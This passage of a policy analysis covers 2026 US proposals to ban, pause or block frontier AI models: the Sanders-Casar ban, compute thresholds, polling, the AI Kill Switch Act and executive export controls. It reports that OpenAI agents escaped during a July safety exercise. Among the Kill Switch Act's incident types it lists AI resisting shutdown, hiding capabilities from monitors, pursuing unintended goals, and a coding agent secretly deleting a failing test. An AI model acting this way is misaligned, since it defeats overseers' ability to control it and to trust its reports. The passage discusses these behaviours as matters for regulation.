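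The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a more general answer, which the Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* repeats. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right about the need for experts, but usually an agency first decides whether something falls into the category, and the crime is ignoring that decision. The bill could work this way if the department had to publish a finding before anyone could be prosecuted. This would cause delay, as with Canada's rule on embryo donors.

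### Capability, purpose or computing power

Drafters of an AI ban have much the same choices as drafters of a cloning ban. The Sanders-Casar bill uses two of them, defining what it bans by capability and what it pauses by computing power.

Defining the banned systems by capability captures what people fear, and the definition stays accurate as the technology changes. But developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it after training, so a careful company could commit the crime before finding out that it had.

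A definition by purpose would make it a crime to train a model with the aim of creating superintelligence. Companies could evade it by claiming another purpose, such as building a coding assistant. The aim is easier to prove when a company advertises it, as Meta does by calling its AI division Superintelligence Labs and another firm does with the name Safe Superintelligence, but both could change those names. Brian Kerns's 2001 cloning bill had the same flaw.

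A definition based on computing power counts the operations used to train a model. A company knows this number in advance, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, so neither has to know what the model can do. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in under 12 days. The count is only a rough guide to danger, since a large model can be harmless and a small one dangerous.

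Sanders had already proposed a ban defined by buildings. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, would have halted new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors can easily see a building site, but the ban would have stopped data centres unrelated to dangerous AI, and companies could have kept training larger models in their existing ones.

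| Definition | When a developer knows it applies | How to evade it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | After testing the trained model | Hide or understate test results | Sanders-Casar ban |
| Purpose | Before starting | Claim a different purpose | None in Congress; compare the Kerns cloning bill |
| Computing power | Before starting | Use more efficient training | Sanders-Casar pause |
| Buildings | Before construction | Use existing centres or build abroad | Data centre moratorium |

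Computing limits also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that pace, after two years a company could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about an eighth as many, and the pause would no longer cover the new model. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a large model's answers or by letting it think for longer when it is in use, and a count of training operations misses much of the benefit of both.

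The other way is that companies keep building bigger computers, so a fixed limit covers more and more models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. That year Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. A limit that once applied to a few leading laboratories would then apply to a large part of the industry. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The pause would therefore stop companies from training new models as large as one released more than three years before Sanders introduced the bill.

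Kumar and Manning found that a limit set relative to the largest training run to date would catch a much steadier number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year. Such a limit would suit a reporting rule better than a pause, because if nobody may train a larger model, the largest run stops growing and the relative limit becomes fixed.

Congress could let an agency change the number. S. 2938, a 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, set its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. An update would then face the same veto points as any other bill while the technology moved on. S. 2938 also defines superintelligence by capability, but it requires both superhuman performance and the ability to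 operate independently for long periods. A chatbot that only answers questions would probably fall outside it, so the definition is less open than the Sanders-Casar performance test to the charge that it covers ordinary products.

A computing limit is good for deciding which developers must identify themselves before training, and a capability test is better for deciding what to forbid. The Sanders-Casar bill sensibly follows this division, but it also pauses every system above the computing limit, including those that any capability test would clear.

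### What Americans tell pollsters

As with cloning, large majorities agree with a cautious principle on AI, but the polls are weaker evidence of support for any particular law.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent combines people who want a conditional pause with people who want a permanent ban, a disagreement that also divides the coalition in Washington. The poll therefore doesn't show how many voters support the Sanders-Casar ban. Many of the cloning polls also came from groups with a position on the issue.

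In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults about the trade-off between AI rules and faster development, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Nine per cent wanted development as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Because the question included a trade-off, the result is better evidence of support for rules than simple agreement that AI should be safe. But existing rules were very light, and keeping rules is a much smaller step than halting the training of large models.

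In the same survey, about eight in ten said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people therefore want the country both to be cautious and to lead, and supporters and opponents of a pause can each cite the answer that suits them. The survey asked about slowing down without mentioning China, and about leading without mentioning danger. A poll that made people choose between safer AI in second place and riskier AI in first would be more useful to a senator than either question.

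Support also varied with wording when the proposal stayed the same. In spring 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers had called for a six-month pause, YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support, depending on how it described the idea. Rethink Priorities, a research group, worded its question differently and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Support varied much less than it did for research cloning, which suggests that opinion on a pause is somewhat firmer, although none of these questions mentioned prison or a new department.

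The polls also don't show which aspect of AI would affect people's votes. In 2026 Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than a year earlier, according to a poll that Fortune mentions. A voter who objects to a data centre near home may like Sanders's position without having any view on superintelligence.

### Who wants a ban, a pause or only rules

Supporters of action fall into three broad groups, and people in the same group often have different reasons.

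| Position | Supporters | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Sanders, Casar and other progressives; some employees of AI companies | No superintelligence, at home or abroad |
| Conditional ban or pause | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers; the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A stop until safety is established, or if other countries also stop |
| Safety rules or an agreement | Alliance for Secure AI, Ro Khanna, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Audits, standards, or inspections agreed with China |

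Hinton and Bengio signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and strong public support. Sanders quoted this call in the findings of his U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. His later bill omits both conditions and sets no end date for its ban.

The company employees who endorsed the bill may hold views closer to Hinton's than to Sanders's. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", Cappelletti reported. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and the chance that it goes right would give him a reason not to support a permanent ban.

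The heads of two leading companies have supported slowing down on a condition that no American law can meet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes both. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders introduced the superintelligence bill. Casar has noticed that some people in the industry cite the lack of an international agreement as an argument against a mandatory pause at home.

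Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that the problem needed "a more measured approach". He wants Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to reach an enforceable deal. Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is milder still. Common Dreams reported that they proposed it on the day Sanders announced his ban, and that it relies on voluntary federal standards.

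On cloning, each camp preferred no law to the other's bill. The AI camps look different, because their proposals mostly differ in strength. Supporters of a ban can accept audits as a start, and supporters of audits can hope that a call for a ban makes their own position look moderate. This is closer to bargaining over a tobacco tax, so a partial deal should be easier than it was on cloning. The main exception is a federal rule that overrides stricter state laws, because supporters of a ban might reasonably think it worse than no law.

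The Sanders-Casar bill may still lose some Republicans who would vote to forbid superintelligence, because it also includes a new Cabinet department and a plan for international agreements. Sanders has found allies on the right. He and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended the same conference on AI in September, and both oppose new data centres. But Bannon can't vote on the bill. A vote on a bill containing only the ban would show how many Republicans object to the ban itself, but nobody has yet offered one.

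Industry money mostly supports the people who want the fewest rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, to promote regulation rather than a ban. Together, the first two sums are more than nine times the third, though these are amounts raised or promised and not a full account of spending.

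The sums may matter less than they seem to, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side of a lobbying fight had little advantage. The biotechnology industry stopped the total cloning ban with a much smaller campaign and without a president's support.

### The case against a ban and the replies

#### Medicine

Casar himself said he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" that AI might bring. If the most capable systems would speed up research, each year of a pause would delay cures for people who are already ill.

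Sponsors can reply that the pause leaves much of medical AI alone. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ operations that would trigger the pause. This reply is weaker than it was a few years ago because scientists increasingly use large general models as well as specialised ones.

A hypothetical example could assume that new systems above the limit would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, which is a very optimistic guess. A one-year pause would then lead to six million more deaths. It would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of superintelligence killing all eight billion people by more than about one in 1,300. Many supporters of a ban think the danger is far greater than that. The medical argument against a pause is therefore strong only if the pause wouldn't reduce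 the danger.

The pause could also last much longer than a year, since it would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 largely by moving 22 existing agencies into it. An AI department would have far fewer government experts to draw on, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Trump could also tell the Justice Department not to enforce the pause, as he did with the TikTok law.

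#### China

Trump told the United Nations that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If a ban stops American companies while China continues development, the first superintelligence will belong to a rival government, and the United States will have given up its best means of defence.

The argument about China assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first could control it. If nobody could, building it first would bring no advantage, and a Chinese system would endanger China as much as everyone else. But if a careful government could control it, the argument is strong, and a ban by one country alone would be a serious mistake. Sanders believes AI is already escaping its makers' control, which is both his reason for the ban and his reply to the argument about China.

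Trump's claim of a large lead also slightly weakens his position, because a country that is far ahead can pause briefly, though not indefinitely, without losing its lead. Sanders urged Trump to agree limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, and the bill would make such agreements American policy. But the domestic pause would take effect without them. An American pause might persuade China that the offer was sincere, or it might remove China's reason to agree to any limits.

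The United Nations talks on cloning are a discouraging precedent for an international agreement on AI. They failed even though cloning had no military value, partly because a treaty meant little without the countries that had the laboratories. AI is easier in one respect, because two countries lead the field and an agreement between them would cover most of the largest training runs.

#### A ban on something undefined

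Opponents say that Congress should not create a serious crime that nobody can define. They have some support, because the performance test changed between 3 and 23 September from AI that equals people to AI that beats them, and the sponsors had used the same word for both. Better drafting could answer much of this objection by naming tests, excluding systems below a computing limit, or requiring the department to make a finding before anyone could be prosecuted. The bill's critics would still oppose it, as the biotechnology industry still opposed Weldon's cloning ban after he had corrected several defects the industry had found in 1998.

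### The comparison with human cloning

Campaigners for a ban often cite human cloning as evidence that people can give up a powerful technology. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has argued for several years that humanity chose not to clone people even though scientists could have tried and there was money in it, and that it can make the same choice about superintelligence.

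The legal claim is wrong for the United States, which has only partial measures against human cloning. Many other countries do ban it, so the claim is more accurate about "humanity" than about America. Campaigners could fairly say that the absence of any verified cloned birth anywhere matters more than whether a law exists.

But the restraint on cloning was easy for other reasons. The technique was too difficult, few customers wanted a cloned child, and no government thought its rivals would gain power by producing one. These conditions, which held back cloning without a law, are mostly missing for AI. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, more than a billion people use it, and the president describes its most advanced form as a prize that one country will win.

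Heritable genome editing is the closer comparison, because it became easy enough for one determined scientist to do despite the guidelines. That case supports having a statute rather than relying on a norm, which helps the argument for a ban on superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that Congress will pass one.

AI is easier to police than cloning in one important way. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can find, whereas cloning needs little more than the equipment of a fertility clinic. The old objection that nobody could enforce a ban at the laboratory stage is therefore weaker for AI, but the efficiency gains that make computing limits outdated will gradually erode this advantage.

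A narrow cloning ban is most like a law that would let companies train superintelligence for research but forbid them to release it, which is a closer parallel than the one campaigners usually draw. The Sanders-Casar bill forbids development as well as deployment. House Republicans argued in 2001 that nobody could police implantation once laboratories had stocks of embryos. The July incident makes that argument look stronger for AI than it did for cloning, because a cloned embryo can't leave the laboratory by itself.

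## Proposals to let the government block a model's release

Other 2026 proposals would leave companies free to develop AI but let the government stop the release or use of a particular model. They are milder than a ban on superintelligence and have sponsors from both parties. Since June, the Trump administration has controlled some releases without a new law.

The power to block a model's release can take several forms, which differ mainly in whether a company can release the model while officials are still deciding. Under licensing, the company must wait for the government's approval. Under a blocking power with a deadline, it may release the model unless the government objects in time. Under a shutdown power, the government acts only after release. Suppose testers need 45 days to find that a model can help design a pathogen, and the law gives them 30 days to object. The public never gets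 the model under licensing, gets it on day 30 under the deadline, and can use it for 45 days if the government has only a shutdown power.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out a similar weakness in one proposal for mandatory testing before release. The testers could not block a model, and companies could release it if the results missed a deadline. The rule would therefore depend on whether the testing agency had enough staff to finish on time.

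### What the milder power gains and gives up

Members of Congress can support a power to stop one model without deciding whether the technology should exist, as a ban on development would require. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, says that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, endorsed the same bill as a step in the right direction, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). People with opposite hopes for AI can prefer the same bill to no law, unlike the two sides in the cloning debate.

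A precise definition of the technology also matters less than it does under a criminal ban, where engineers need to know in advance what they may not build. A company subject to a shutdown power has to obey an order about a particular model, so a vague law is less likely to send someone to prison unexpectedly. But a vague law gives more discretion to the official who issues the order, and members of Congress who distrust that official have a reason to vote no.

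The main drawback is that the system already exists when the government acts. A company can switch off its own servers, but someone may have stolen a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the developer can no longer control them. A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. After release, customers may depend on a model so much that switching it off causes harm too.

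### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Moran in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary of homeland security could update these definitions each year.

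The secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to act after a "covered incident" outside testing. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
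- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two are very broad. A coding agent that secretly deletes a failing test to make its work look finished might meet both. Such breadth would be a serious flaw in a criminal ban, but this bill requires the secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident, and nobody would shut down a model over one deleted test. The breadth matters more for reporting, because companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of learning of it or risk a penalty of up to $2 million a day. They might therefore send the department thousands of trivial reports.

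Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the OpenAI breach and to the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had restricted in June. The emergency power probably would not have applied in either case. Officials worried about what Anthropic's models could do, but the bill requires that an incident has already happened. OpenAI's agents did escape, but during a safety exercise, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the testing ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The sponsors could settle the point by adding a sentence to the bill.

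An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no limit on how long an order can last.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so it could not afford to resist for long. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could, in theory, pay the fine and keep operating. For such a company, the attorney general's power to ask a court to step in matters more than the fine.

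The bill would not override state AI laws, so it avoids the preemption dispute. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring developers to keep a guaranteed way to shut down their systems. As with cloning, the poll shows support for a principle. It is harder to agree on when the homeland security secretary may order a shutdown.

On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill has not become law and will expire with this Congress.

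### The Senate draft

The Senate proposal had more powerful sponsors but no published text. Majority Leader John Thune negotiated it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl News report, the three were close to a deal, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt its models by injunction.

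By September the draft had three main parts. It would give AI developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

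The law already imposes a duty of care on surgeons, who are liable for a failed operation only if they were careless. Rozen (2026) reported a few days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that the commerce secretary could ask an AI company to prove it was taking reasonable steps. Under this standard, Congress would not have to list every dangerous capability or update the list as models improve. But a company can't be sure its precautions are reasonable until an official or a judge has reviewed them.

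The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, which would provide the main evidence for blocking a model. If companies tested their own models, the government would rarely have grounds to object. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, since there were only about five leading laboratories.

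Preempting state laws drew a different set of opponents. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 17 other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their minimum demands were binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that let states go further. A bill that blocked unsafe models but voided state laws would therefore not have met these demands, which did not include a power to block releases.

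The talks had strong public pressure behind them. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of several large AI companies called for slower development. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators were divided over how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

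### The SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require the leading laboratories to have safety plans and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority over models that pose what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

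Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this standard doesn't seem to require that an incident has already happened, so it might cover a model that is dangerous because of what it can do. But as Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes, the standard doesn't specify what evidence officials would need. The bill will have to define that, and members are most likely to disagree over the definition.

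The outline would let states pass stricter laws, and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her support shows that at least one Republican will accept a federal minimum that states can exceed, although most of the party's recent proposals would have barred stricter state laws. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so the bill will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress.

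The table compares the three proposals.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | A model the government judges unsafe | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Probably the commerce secretary | Federal government |
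| Standard | Action proportionate to the incident | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Not yet defined |
| Appeal | To the secretary, then the D.C. Circuit; no automatic pause | Federal court | A promise of due process |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Not public | Civil penalties |
| State AI laws | Kept | Overridden | Kept, as a floor |
| Status, December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Talks stalled in September | Bill text to come |

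The FRONTIER Act also includes an emergency power, but ARI objects that the bill otherwise lets developers decide whether to release dangerous models.

### What the executive has done without a new law

While Congress negotiated, the Trump administration decided when companies could release their best models. In an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called this a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

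| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models returned |
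| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finished its framework but did not publish it |

Under the June order, companies could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

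The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because American rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company can't easily tell which of its millions of users are foreign. An export rule could therefore take a product off the domestic market.

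OpenAI complied without a formal order. It said it didn't think this kind of government access process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, since OpenAI complied two weeks later, but a company might also agree to a short delay because it wants good relations with the government or shares its concerns.

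Within about two weeks of the clearance, OpenAI disclosed the July breach, and Lieu's office named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model responsible. The breach is only weak evidence against the review, because the government was deciding whether the public could use the model, and the escape happened in OpenAI's own testing. But it does show that a power to block release doesn't cover a developer's internal testing.

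### The legal basis and its weak points

The export controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of commercial technology for national security reasons. The act exempts most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the department can act within days and a company has few ways to stop it.

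The weakness is that the law is about exports, so it lets the department keep a model from foreigners but gives it no clear power to keep one from Americans. A company that checked its customers' identities could sell to Americans only, and the department would need another reason to object. Export controls also don't address the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, because that danger doesn't depend on who buys the model. Lieu's office said the department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

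The June order does not rely on any statute, so it can't require anyone to get approval, and Just Security expects courts to block any attempt to turn it into a permit system. The Supreme Court's rejection of the bump stock rule in 2024 suggests that an agency risks losing in court when it stretches an old law to cover a new device. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, so the system may last as long as companies find it easier to cooperate than to sue.

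The Constitution may also limit the executive and Congress. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech and says any licensing law should include protections in case they do. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights are public.

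The administration's approach has critics on both the left and right, and some of their objections concern its motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since early in the year over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action was meant to hurt the company. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the priority seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, because Mythos was a real security concern.

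Other objections would apply to any president. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may say. The same objection applies to a statutory licensing system, unless the law limits the reasons for refusing a license and lets courts review refusals quickly.

### Whether this will raise or lower the pressure for a law

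Executive action could reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a statute by giving members a reason to wait, as the FDA's claim of authority over cloning did in 1998 and the bump stock rule probably did after 2018. Members can now say that the government has shown it can take a dangerous model off the market. A Republican who votes for a statute would also be limiting a Republican president. Companies on good terms with the White House may come to prefer private conversations to published rules.

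The argument that it will raise the pressure starts with the effect on companies. The FDA's claim did the biotechnology industry no harm, but the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's main products away from paying customers and delayed one of OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry soon wished for a return to regulation like President Biden's. Transformer notes that even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though the company wants a different process.

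Opponents of the president also have a reason to want a law. The Center for American Progress asks Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Democrats who fear how Trump might use the present system could vote for such a bill to limit him, and members who fear AI could vote for it to strengthen the government.

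The second argument seems stronger, but only as an argument for a law about procedure. Companies that dislike unpredictable orders want clear criteria and a right of appeal, but they have no reason to want a ban on superintelligence. If anything, a working procedure for stopping dangerous models would make a ban look less necessary, just as the FDA's claim made the narrow cloning ban look less necessary.

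The events of 2026 can't settle the question. The Kill Switch Act came six weeks after the Commerce Department's action and days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, so either could have prompted it. The Senate talks stalled while both events were still recent, so industry discontent has not yet been enough to produce an agreement.

### What to watch from January 2027

The Senate talks will have to restart under different leaders. Thune will lose control of the schedule and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair, but Democrats will still need four Republican votes for cloture, and Thune and Cruz could provide two of them. The president may also veto a bill that limits presidential discretion.

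The text of the SAFE AI Act will show whether its sponsors can agree on what should trigger an order. If they require an incident, the power will come too late for some dangers. If they allow an order based on what a model can do, they will need to say who tests it and how much proof is enough. A bill that left these decisions to the secretary might be easier to pass but would give the most power to an administration that many Democrats distrust.

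Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings on the unpublished framework and subpoena the documents. Evidence of favouritism would strengthen the case for court review, but if the documents show careful testing, some members may decide to leave the system alone.

California may act before Congress does. In November the state published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature starting in January, according to Bureau of AI. If California gained that power, companies would have a new reason to want a federal law and to insist that it override state laws.

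A lawsuit could change the timetable more abruptly. If the administration restricts another model and the developer sues and wins, the government would lose its main tool for restricting models, and members of Congress who had relied on the executive to act would have to decide whether to replace it. If the administration wins, it would have less need for Congress to act.
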